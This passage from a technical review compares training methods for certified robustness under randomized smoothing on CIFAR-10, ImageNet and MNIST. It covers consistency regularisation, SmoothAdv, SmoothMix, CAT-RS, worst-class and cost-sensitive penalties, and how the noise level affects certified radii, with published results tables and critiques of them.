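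Some of the improvement may come from training on two noisy copies of each image, since the baseline uses only one. Sun and colleagues got an ACR of 0.486 at σ = 0.25 from Gaussian training with four copies, well above the 0.424 in the table. A baseline with two copies would have shown how much the penalty contributes.

Consistency regularisation and adversarial training have practically equal ACRs at σ = 0.5, but the certified accuracy of consistency regularisation is 11 points higher at radius 0 and 6 points lower at radius 1.5. A user who cares about large perturbations would still choose adversarial training. An ACR can hide such differences, and Sun and colleagues later found that methods with a higher ACR consistently lose robustness on hard inputs. Jeong and Shin also added the penalty to adversarial training, which raised the ACR further at σ = 1.

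### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet models were ResNet-50s trained for 90 epochs with λ = 5. Jeong and Shin certified 500 images, as earlier studies had done.

| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.825 |
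| 0.5 | Consistency | 55 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.822 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 0.875 |
| 1.0 | Adversarial | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 1.040 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 17 | 0.982 |

The penalty's gain over Gaussian training is 12% at both noise levels, much smaller than on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1 the penalty lowers certified accuracy by 1 to 3 points up to radius 1.0 and raises it by 2 to 6 points beyond that. Adversarial training matches the penalty at σ = 0.5 and does better at σ = 1, where it leads by 3 or 4 points at radii from 2.0 to 3.0 and by 1 point at 3.5.

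Jeong and Shin stress that they matched adversarial training with a single fixed setting, λ = 5, but the method still needed some tuning, because they lowered the entropy weight η from 0.5 to 0.1 at σ = 1. A lower entropy weight makes sense at high noise. With 1,000 classes and a very noisy image, a spread-out average is often appropriate, and a strong entropy term would force the network to favor one class too early.

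### Copies, architectures and cost

MACER loses much of its benefit with few noisy copies of each input, whereas consistency regularisation is far less sensitive to the number of copies, at least on MNIST. Going from two to eight copies raised its average certified radius (ACR) from 0.926 to 0.929 at σ = 0.25, from 1.657 to 1.667 at σ = 0.5 and from 1.740 to 1.762 at σ = 1.

The reason is probably that sampling distorts the two penalties differently. Two copies can make MACER's estimated radius much too large, which turns the penalty off on inputs where it should still apply. Sampling instead makes the divergence too small, because the average of a few copies lies closer to each copy than the exact average does. For small disagreements, the expected divergence with k copies is about 1 − 1/k times the true one, which is half for two copies and seven eighths for eight. Using two copies therefore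 has roughly the same effect as halving λ. With only one copy, the divergence is zero because the average is the copy itself.

Using two copies per image also keeps training fast. On one graphics card at σ = 0.5, consistency regularisation took 8.7 hours on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as Gaussian training. Almost all the extra time is spent on the second copy, since the penalty needs only scores the network has already computed. Both methods used 2.9 GB of memory. The best adversarial configuration took 23.1 hours, 2.7 times as long as consistency regularisation, for nearly the same ACR.

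To check whether λ = 10 carries over to other networks, Jeong and Shin trained two smaller architectures on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The table gives the ACR. "Default" adversarial training uses one fixed configuration, while "tuned" uses the settings that worked best on the 110-layer network.

| Training | ResNet-110 | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.494 |
| Stability | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
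| MACER | 0.691 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| Adversarial, default | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| Adversarial, tuned | 0.717 | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| Consistency | 0.720 | 0.686 | 0.661 |

The penalty weight transfers well to the two smaller networks, but consistency regularisation loses its lead over adversarial training there. The default adversarial configuration is slightly better on both, by 0.006 and 0.010. The tuned configuration does worse than the default on these networks, so its advantage on the 110-layer network depended on a search on that architecture. For someone training a new network who can't run such a search, consistency regularisation with λ = 10 gives a similar result in less than half the time.

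### What the reviewers questioned

All four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers supported accepting the paper, mainly because the method is simple and performs well. Their main concerns were its novelty, the evidence and its accuracy on clean images.

One reviewer found the novelty limited because the method follows the error decomposition of Zhai and colleagues. Another objected that the experiments seemed to be single runs even though some differences were small. The published paper adds five runs of each method on MNIST, where the standard deviation of the ACR was at most 0.002 for both Gaussian training and consistency regularisation. The penalty's gains, from 0.017 to 0.119, were much larger than that. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results still come from single runs, which matters for the near-ties with adversarial training but hardly for the gains over Gaussian training.

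The same reviewer noted that MACER was more accurate on clean images and at small radii. In the published results this is true only at σ = 0.25, where MACER labels 79.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 75.8% for consistency regularisation. The two are level at σ = 0.5, and consistency regularisation is 5 points ahead at σ = 1.

The reviewer also questioned a comparison of confidence. For one MNIST image and 10,000 noise draws, Jeong and Shin had plotted the gap between the log-probability of the correct class and that of its strongest rival. Consistency regularisation produced smaller but steadier gaps than the other methods, while MACER's reached into the hundreds. The reviewer objected that a large gap in outputs does not make a network robust, because robustness depends on the input's distance to the decision boundary. That is true of an ordinary network. For a smoothed classifier,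 the theorem converts the share of noisy copies with a positive gap into a distance, so the plot is relevant because it shows that share, but the size of the gaps does not affect the radius. One image is also too few to compare training methods.

A third reviewer asked why the ImageNet comparison did not include adversarial training combined with the penalty. The published paper also omits this combination, so the evidence that the two methods work better together comes only from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

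## Penalties that depend on how hard each input is

ADRE and consistency regularisation apply one penalty weight λ to every training image, and MACER applies one λ to every image it labels correctly. But a larger radius on one image can lower the maximum radius possible on another. Suppose an image x has a certified radius R, and an image x′ with a different label lies at distance d from x. The prediction cannot change within R of x, so the certified radius of x′ is at most d − R, and if R exceeds d the classifier misclassifies x′. With d = 1.0, raising the radius of x from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the limit for x′ from 0.5 to 0.2.

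This conflict arises only between images that lie close together. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) gives a reason that also applies to isolated images. Some noisy copies are so hard to recognise that a network can label them correctly only by memorising the noise, and forcing it to do so may harm its predictions elsewhere. A uniform λ applies the penalty to those copies too. MACER's drop in accuracy at large λ fits this explanation.

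### SmoothAdv and its fixed attack size

Most papers compare their penalty with SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues. It adds no penalty term and instead changes the images on which the network trains:

1. Draw m noise vectors for an image x.
2. Starting from x, take T gradient steps that lower the correct class's average score over those m noisy copies, staying within a distance ε of x.
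3. Add the same m noise vectors to the attacked image and train on the results with cross-entropy and the original label.

Reusing the noise keeps the attack stable. Attacking the base classifier without averaging over noise gave noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius.

The attack size ε is the same for every image, which makes SmoothAdv as uniform as a penalty with one λ. The Lipschitz argument behind the certified radius shows what this means for easy and hard inputs. An attack of size ε can lower Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) by at most ε/σ, so the loss of the average score can rise to at most −log Φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − ε/σ). For ε = σ, the limits are:

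| Average score of the correct class | Loss before the attack | Largest loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.097 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.841 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 4.487 |

On the most confident image, the attack can multiply the loss by almost ten, which pushes the network to keep widening a lead that Gaussian training would not widen. But in absolute terms, the loss grows most on the image with a score of 0.10, which the network already misclassifies. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy at radius 0. Salman and colleagues found that a larger ε reduces certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

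Two later methods build on adversarial training. AdvMacer, introduced in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), combines it with MACER's reward for a larger radius and trains about three times faster than MACER. *DRF* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2024) replaces the separate limit on how far each image may move with a limit on how far the whole data distribution may shift, so some images can move further than others. This framework includes the fixed-size attack as a special case and gives finer control over the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

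### SmoothMix and overconfidence near an image

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) studied a smoothed classifier's predictions around an image. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with perturbations of increasing size and measured the average vote probabilities of a 110-layer network at σ = 0.5.

| Attack size | Correct class | Strongest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 24.2% |
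| 2 | 24.3% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 82.0% |

At a distance of 3, the network is already more confident in a wrong class than it was in the correct class on the original image. High confidence means a large certified radius for the wrong label, which limits the certified radius for the correct one. Some of the attacked images have lost the features of their original class without clearly gaining those of another, so the confidence is unjustified.

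SmoothMix lowers it in three steps. It first attacks the averaged score as SmoothAdv does, but without a limit ε. The T steps of length α do keep the search within a distance of αT, which is 8σ in the main experiments and so about twice the largest radius that certification can return. It then picks a random share t between 0 and 0.5 and mixes the original image x with the attacked image x̃:

x_mix = (1 − t) · x + t · x̃.

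The training target for the mixed image is a mixture too, of the network's averaged output at x and equal scores for all C classes:

y_mix = (1 − t) · ẑ(x) + t · (1/C).

Finally, the method adds noise to x_mix, computes the cross-entropy against y_mix, and adds this term, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary loss on noisy copies of x. Jeong and colleagues cap t at 0.5 because some attacked images really resemble a class, and it would be wrong to teach the network to be undecided about those.

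SmoothMix sets a lower target for harder inputs. With ten classes, an image whose correct class has an average score of 0.9 gets a target of 0.5 for that class at the halfway point, while an image with an average of 0.4 gets 0.25. At t = 0 the target is the network's own average, and the term becomes the plain form of consistency regularisation.

An optional variant computes the ordinary loss on the image after the first attack step instead of on x. This adds a little of SmoothAdv's effect without extra computation, since the attack has already produced that image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the variant raised the ACR from 0.715 to 0.737 but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 65.0% to 61.8%. At σ = 0.25, it lowered the ACR slightly, from 0.553 to 0.548.

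The method is less sensitive to λ than consistency regularisation is. On MNIST at σ = 1, every λ from 1 to 16 gave an ACR between 1.789 and 1.820, whereas consistency regularisation collapsed above λ = 20. Using fewer, longer attack steps to cover the same total distance made little difference, and even a single step worked nearly as well. Restricting the attack to a fixed distance made the results worse.

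### CAT-RS: estimating confidence

SmoothMix adapts the target but applies the same loss to every image. CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing) varies the loss by image. The vote probability of the correct class determines the certified radius, so Jeong, Kim and Shin use a rough estimate of it to identify images that can be trained for more robustness.

For each training image the method draws M noisy copies, usually four, and counts the share p̂ that the base classifier labels correctly. It then draws a random number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. K is the number of copies the network would get right on a fresh draw if its accuracy on this image stayed as it is. Both parts of the loss depend on K:

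L = L_low + λ · 1{K = M} · L_high.

L_low applies to every image. L_high applies only when K equals M.

Because K is random, the switch is gradual. The table, calculated from the definition of K, shows how often L_high is active with four copies.

| True vote probability of the correct class | Chance that L_high is active |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

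MACER also switches its penalty on and off, but its threshold is the point where an input becomes correctly classified. CAT-RS mostly does not penalize inputs near that point.

### The loss for low-confidence inputs

L_low sorts the copies by their cross-entropy, adds up the K smallest values and divides by M. It leaves out the hardest copies, which have the most influence on Gaussian training.

Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 on four copies of an image. It classifies three of the four correctly, so p̂ = 0.75. K is 4 on about 32% of draws, 3 on 42%, 2 on 21% and lower on 5%. The copy with a score of 0.10 enters the loss only when K = 4. The expected loss is 0.34, compared with 0.77 for Gaussian training on the same copies.

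Early in training, the network gets almost everything wrong, so K would be zero for most images and the network would never learn them. The method therefore always keeps at least the easiest copy. On ImageNet, early predictions among 1,000 classes are almost never right, so K instead depends on the confidence of a network trained beforehand.

### The loss for high-confidence inputs

An image with a vote probability near 1 has the opposite problem. Nearly all its noisy copies are already correct, and training rarely meets the few that are not. L_high searches for them. It shifts each noise vector δᵢ by up to ε in the direction that moves the network's scores furthest from a target ŷ, and then trains on the worst result:

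L_high = maxᵢ max over ‖δᵢ* − δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_c ŷ_c · log(ŷ_c / z_c(x + δᵢ*)).

The search takes four steps with ε = 1.0 and rescales each shifted noise vector to keep its original mean and standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a noise vector has a length of about 28, so it still looks like ordinary Gaussian noise after a shift of 1.0. SmoothAdv uses averaged scores to move the image and all its noisy copies in the same direction. CAT-RS shifts each copy separately, without averaging.

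The target ŷ is the vote distribution of another network, trained beforehand with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, instead of the plain label. An image on which this network's votes are split gets a softer target, and the loss can reach zero with finite logits.

Computing these targets for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, would take about 21 hours at the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues measured. The published training time of 25.3 hours probably excludes this, because the paper attributes that time only to the number of copies and the adversarial search. However, the targets do not depend on the noise level of the final classifier, so the same set can be used for classifiers at every noise level.

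### Results and ablations for CAT-RS

The table gives the ACR on the full CIFAR-10 test set, as reported by Jeong, Kim and Shin, with training times on one graphics card.

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 4.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.790 | 23.1 |
| Consistency | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 | 8.7 |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 | 0.737 | 0.773 | 12.5 |
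| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 25.3 |

At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS also beats the best model that Salman and colleagues released, whose ACR of 0.717 is higher than the SmoothAdv figure above. On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, CAT-RS reached an ACR of 1.071, against 1.047 for SmoothMix and 1.040 for SmoothAdv. It labelled 44% of the images correctly at radius 0, the same as Gaussian training, compared with 40% for the other two.

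Unlike most papers on the subject, this paper repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison with five random seeds. At σ = 0.5, on 2,000 test images, the average certified radius (mean ± standard deviation across seeds) was 0.753 ± 0.003 for CAT-RS, 0.736 ± 0.006 for SmoothMix, 0.717 ± 0.003 for consistency regularisation and 0.701 ± 0.015 for SmoothAdv. The ranking of the first three is therefore not due to random variation in training.

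Jeong, Kim and Shin also ran an ablation study on the loss, using a 20-layer network at σ = 0.5 and 1,000 test images. The certified accuracies are in percent.

| Loss | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| L_high only | 0.685 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 20.7 |
| Gaussian + L_high on all inputs | 0.694 | 62.4 | 34.4 | 17.6 |
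| L_low + L_high on all inputs | 0.706 | 59.7 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Full CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7 | 36.2 | 20.6 |

The worst-case search alone accounts for 0.162 of the total gain of 0.187. Replacing Gaussian training with L_low adds 0.012, and restricting L_high to confident inputs adds 0.004. With 1,000 images, one ACR has a standard error of about 0.02, so neither of the last two gains is well established. Judging by its design, the restriction should protect accuracy on hard inputs, but accuracy at radius 0 falls by 2 points and certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rises by 2. Perhaps confident inputs dominate the gradient once L_high excludes the others.

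Changes to L_high had about as large an effect. Averaging over the shifted copies instead of taking the worst one gave an ACR of 0.694. Using the average prediction on the four copies as the target, which avoids the separate network, also gave 0.694, and using the plain label as the target gave 0.701.

Using more copies did not always raise the ACR, which was 0.684 for M = 2, 0.710 for M = 4 and 0.697 for M = 8, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 61.2% to 54.7%. The published row for M = 1 contains an error, since its certified accuracies are identical to those of Gaussian training but its ACR is 0.661 instead of about 0.52.

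Comparing methods at equal accuracy is a better way to judge the per-input treatment. On MNIST at σ = 1, consistency regularisation, SmoothMix and CAT-RS each have a setting that labels about 95% of digits correctly at radius 0. At radius 2.0, these settings certify 41.9%, 44.4% and 45.3% of digits. The per-input methods do improve the tradeoff, but SmoothMix already gives most of the improvement.

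### A penalty for the worst-served class

Hardness also differs between classes. A smoothed classifier can do well on average but badly on one class, and in 2025 two groups designed training objectives around particular classes. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, try to raise the certified accuracy of the class where it is lowest.

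The analysis starts from a confusion matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j images that the smoothed classifier labels i. The diagonal is set to zero, so column j adds up to the error rate on class j. The theorem bounds the worst class's error on new data by the sum of two terms. The first is μ times the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix on the training data, where μ is a constant no larger than the square root of the number of classes. The second depends on the network's weights and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images.

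The bound should use the largest singular value, not the largest eigenvalue. If the classifier's only mistake is to call some cats dogs, the matrix has a single non-zero entry and all its eigenvalues are zero, although cats have a positive error rate. The algorithm computes singular values, so only the wording is affected. Simulations with random matrices gave values of μ close to 1, but random matrices tend to spread errors over all classes. If only cats are misclassified, and their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, μ must be 3.

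During training the method repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Build the confusion matrix from 100 noisy copies of each training image.
2. Compute the singular vectors u and v that belong to its largest singular value.
3. For an image of class j that the smoothed classifier labels i, add a cross-entropy-like term with weight u_i · v_j.

The entry v_j is large for classes that are often misclassified, and u_i is large for labels that are often predicted by mistake, so the extra weight falls on the most common confusions of the classes with the most errors. Unlike MACER's penalty, this one concentrates on mistakes. The added term raises every wrong class's output by 0.1, so the penalty also affects inputs that the classifier gets right by a narrow margin.

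Jin and colleagues fine-tuned 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs. The table gives certified accuracy in percent before and after.

| Starting network | Radius | Overall | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 32 → 42 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 20 → 24 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 63.4 → 63.2 | 36 → 42 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 22 → 28 |
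| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4 → 41.2 | 14 → 20 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4 → 23.6 | 2 → 4 |

The penalty barely lowers overall accuracy. The gains for the worst class are hard to judge because the test used only 50 images per class. One image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points, and a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The worst class improves at every noise level and radius, which is some evidence of a real gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain. At radius 1.0 it amounts to one extra image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 26% to 32% at radius 0 and from 2% to 4% at radius 0.15, again on 50 images.

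### Training against costly mistakes

Sometimes the user knows in advance that some mistakes are worse than others. For example, calling a malignant tumour benign is worse than the reverse. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, represent these preferences with a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each way of mistaking one class for another. A class is sensitive if mistaking it for at least one other class has a nonzero cost.

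In the two-sided formula for the certified radius, the most probable costly class replaces the runner-up. For vote probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for deer, the ordinary radius is 0.68σ. If only the confusion with deer is costly, the radius is 0.90σ. This larger radius is a weaker guarantee, since a perturbation within it may still change the prediction from cat to dog.

Certification computes both this radius and the ordinary one-sided radius and returns the larger. As with T-CERTIFY, choosing the radius after seeing the votes can raise the error rate above the stated α, here to at most 1.5α.

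The training method, Margin-CS, adds MACER-like hinge penalties to the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary inputs get a single penalty with a low cap. Sensitive inputs get a penalty for each costly confusion, multiplied by its cost. These penalties have a cap four times as high and three times the weight. As in MACER, only inputs with a positive radius are penalized.

Xin and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and treated cats as the sensitive class. The last two columns give the share of cats with a certified radius above 0.5, one counting any misclassification and the other only misclassification as a dog.

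| Training | Accuracy at radius 0, all classes | Cats, any confusion | Cats, confusion with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65.4% | 22.3% | 50.4% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 66.9% | 27.1% | 57.1% |
| SmoothAdv, sensitive class reweighted | 66.1% | 53.5% | 80.4% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

Margin-CS roughly doubles the certified share of cats without losing overall accuracy. But when every confusion counts, giving cats more weight in SmoothAdv does almost as well, and the 1.3-point difference is within sampling error for a test set with 1,000 cats. When only one type of confusion counts, Margin-CS leads by 12 points. On skin lesion images, where missing a malignant lesion counted ten times as much as a false alarm, Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the sensitive images, compared with 21.1% for MACER and 21.7% for reweighted SmoothAdv.

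Stronger penalties do cost accuracy. In a separate test, Xin and colleagues raised both penalty weights together:

| Both weights | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified share of cats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
| 4 | 63% | 73% |
| 6 | 58% | 81% |

On ImageNet, even at the chosen settings, protecting the street-sign class raised its certified share from 58% to 84% but lowered overall accuracy from 58.4% to 53.4%. There is also a direct tradeoff between ordinary and sensitive classes. On CIFAR-10, raising the cap for ordinary classes from 2 to 8 reduced the certified share of cats from 70.5% to 46.3% and improved overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

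Overall accuracy can stay the same or improve while accuracy on one class falls sharply. Compared with MACER, Margin-CS cut the error rate on unperturbed images of cats from 40.1% to 11.1%, and the overall error rate also fell. But the share of dogs that the classifier labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. The classifier made fewer other mistakes on dogs, but its accuracy on them still fell from 69.0% to 46.5%.

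## How the penalty interacts with the noise level

The penalties described so far take the noise level σ as given. For the same votes, the certified radius grows in proportion to σ. But a larger σ also hides more of the image, which makes the votes less one-sided. A penalty weight that suits one noise level can therefore be too weak or too strong at another.

### The vote share that a radius requires

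Solving R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for the vote probability shows how decisive the votes must be. An input reaches a certified radius r only if

p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ).

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | 0.99997 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 1.5 | above 0.999999 | 0.9987 | 0.933 |
| 2.0 | above 0.999999 | 0.99997 | 0.977 |

For a radius of 1.0, the base classifier can mislabel at most about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, about 2,300 at σ = 0.5 and about 15,900 at σ = 1.0. Certification with 100,000 copies cannot confirm a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25, because the largest radius it can certify is 3.8σ, which is 0.95.

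Doubling σ increases the certified radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. For example, an input with p_A = 0.977 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 1.0, and at σ = 1.0 it needs p_A = 0.841 to keep that radius. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise, the lower required p_A and the difficulty of classifying noisier images almost cancel at a radius of 1.0, where Jeong and Shin certified about 22% of images at both noise levels.

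If the base classifier's boundary is flat, raising σ lowers p_A just enough to cancel the larger multiplier in the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At distance d from such a boundary, p_A is Φ(d/σ), so the radius is d at every noise level. Changing σ matters in practice because real boundaries curve, because the largest radius that can be certified from a finite number of samples grows with σ, and because a network learns a different classifier from noisier images.

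### Penalty weights at different noise levels

MACER's penalty multiplies the shortfall in the correct class's lead by λσ/2. The cross-entropy depends only on the scores, so this factor sets the penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy. Doubling σ while keeping λ fixed doubles the penalty for the same scores.

The table collects the published weights. Each λ multiplies a different quantity, so only comparisons along a row mean anything.

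| Penalty and dataset | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER, CIFAR-10: λ | 12 | 4 | 0, then 12 |
| MACER, CIFAR-10: λσ/2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0, then 6 |
| MACER, ImageNet: λ | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| MACER, ImageNet: λσ/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| ADRE, CIFAR-10: λ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| ADRE, ImageNet: λ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Consistency, CIFAR-10: λ | 20 | 10 | 10 |
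| Consistency with adversarial training, CIFAR-10: λ | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Up to σ = 0.5, MACER's λ falls as σ rises, and the product λσ/2 stays roughly constant. The ablation by Zhai and colleagues supports using this product to choose λ. A product of 1.0 gives λ = 8 at σ = 0.25, where the ACR was 0.550 against a best of 0.556, and λ = 4 at σ = 0.5, which was the best setting.

On MNIST, Zhai and colleagues kept λ at 16 for every noise level, so the product rose from 2 to 8. At radius 0, MACER matched Gaussian training's 99% accuracy when σ was 0.25, but at σ = 1.0 it reached only 89% while Gaussian training reached 95%, as one would expect if the penalty had grown too strong. The CIFAR-10 setting at σ = 1.0 does not fit this pattern, since its product is 6, four times the product at σ = 0.25. Zhai and colleagues give no reason for starting that run at λ = 0, but a likely one is that a penalty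 this strong would have outweighed the cross-entropy before the network had learned the labels.

ADRE's formula doesn't contain σ, and Feng and colleagues tried the same weights at every noise level. Estimates based on their certified accuracies suggest that λ = 0.1 raised the ACR by about 12% at σ = 0.25, 21% at σ = 0.5 and 5% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, λ = 0.3 did slightly better, raising the ACR by about 8%. Compared with λ = 0.1, it lowered certified accuracy by 2 points at radius 0 and raised it by 1 or 2 points at most radii from 1.0 upwards. ADRE might therefore need a larger weight at high noise, but Feng and colleagues tried none above 0.3.

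Consistency regularisation has no σ in its formula, yet its best weight λ fell as σ rose. The classifier's predictions vary more across noisier copies of an input, so the same λ produces a larger penalty. In an earlier version of the paper, which gave the entropy term the full weight λ, Jeong and Shin reported results for λ = 10 and λ = 20. At σ = 0.5, the larger weight raised the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.725 to 0.737 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 64.8% to 59.0%. At σ = 1.0, it raised the ACR from 0.727 to 0.742 and lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 43.8%. The penalty needed much smaller weights when added to the best adversarial models. It raised their ACR by 0.011 at σ = 0.25 and by 0.014 at σ = 1.0, but made practically no difference at σ = 0.5.

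High noise also reduces the number of inputs on which some penalties act. A classifier trained with MACER labels 79.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at σ = 0.25, 64.2% at σ = 0.5 and 41.4% at σ = 1.0. MACER's penalty skips misclassified inputs, so at σ = 1.0 it acts on about half as many images as at σ = 0.25, if training accuracy is similar to test accuracy. Consistency regularisation acts on every image, but at σ = 1.0 the smoothed classifier mislabels more than half of them, so higher noise increases the risk of reinforcing wrong answers.

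### Classes that shrink as the noise grows

A larger σ lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise level and measured the accuracy of each class.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | ACR | Mean radius of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
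| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The average certified radius (ACR) hardly changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, but the worst class loses half its accuracy. At σ = 1.0 the network recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing shrinks a class's decision region if the region is bounded or open in only some directions. A class whose region extends without limit gains the lost space. Suppose the base classifier assigns one class inside a ball of radius a and another class everywhere outside it. In d dimensions, a noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so most noisy copies of the ball's centre land outside the ball once σ√d exceeds a. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the ball needs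 a radius of about 14 for its centre to keep its class at σ = 0.25, and about 55 at σ = 1.0.

Gaussian training does not always help. In a one-dimensional example in the style of Mohapatra and colleagues, all images of class A lie at 0, while 90% of the class B images lie at −0.05 and 10% at 0.95. With very little noise, a classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly. At σ = 1.0, the best possible classifier for noisy copies assigns everything between about −1.93 and 0.80 to class A. Its smoothed version then labels the point −0.05 as class A with 77% of the votes, so it correctly classifies only the 10% of class B images at 0.95. This happens because those few distant images move the mean of class B to the right of class A, and under heavy noise the classifier can distinguish little more than the means.

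A penalty that widens existing leads would not fix this. In the example, MACER's penalty would widen class A's lead at 0 and have no effect on the misclassified images of class B.

### Training at one noise level and certifying at another

Most published results use the same σ for training and certification. Mohapatra and colleagues tested an extreme mismatch by smoothing networks trained without noise. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy was 78% without noise, 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy and one class reached 98%, so the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label.

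But a moderate mismatch between training and certification noise can help, because the best certification noise differs between images. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 and found the σ that gives each image its largest certified radius. This σ averaged 0.36 for cats and deer, 0.37 for birds, 0.53 for frogs and 0.84 for cars. They suggest that cars may be the class with the unbounded decision region, where the certified radius keeps growing with σ.

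### Searching for the best noise level per image

Kung and Chen's method, QCRS, relies on the shape of the curve that plots an image's radius against σ. They found that for most images the curve rises to a single peak and then falls. Such a curve is quasiconcave, meaning that between any two points it never drops below the lower of them. Few of the curves are concave, a stricter condition that an earlier search method had assumed.

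| Network | Concave curves | Quasiconcave curves |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 16% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 6.7% | 98% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 93% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0% | 90% |

The percentages come from checking the slope at 20 values of σ per image, so they could miss narrow bumps. A single peak allows a simple search:

1. Take the midpoint of the current range of σ and estimate the radius slightly above and slightly below it.
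2. If the radius is larger above, discard the lower half of the range. Otherwise discard the upper half.
3. If both radii are zero, the slope gives no direction, so let the direction of the previous step decide.
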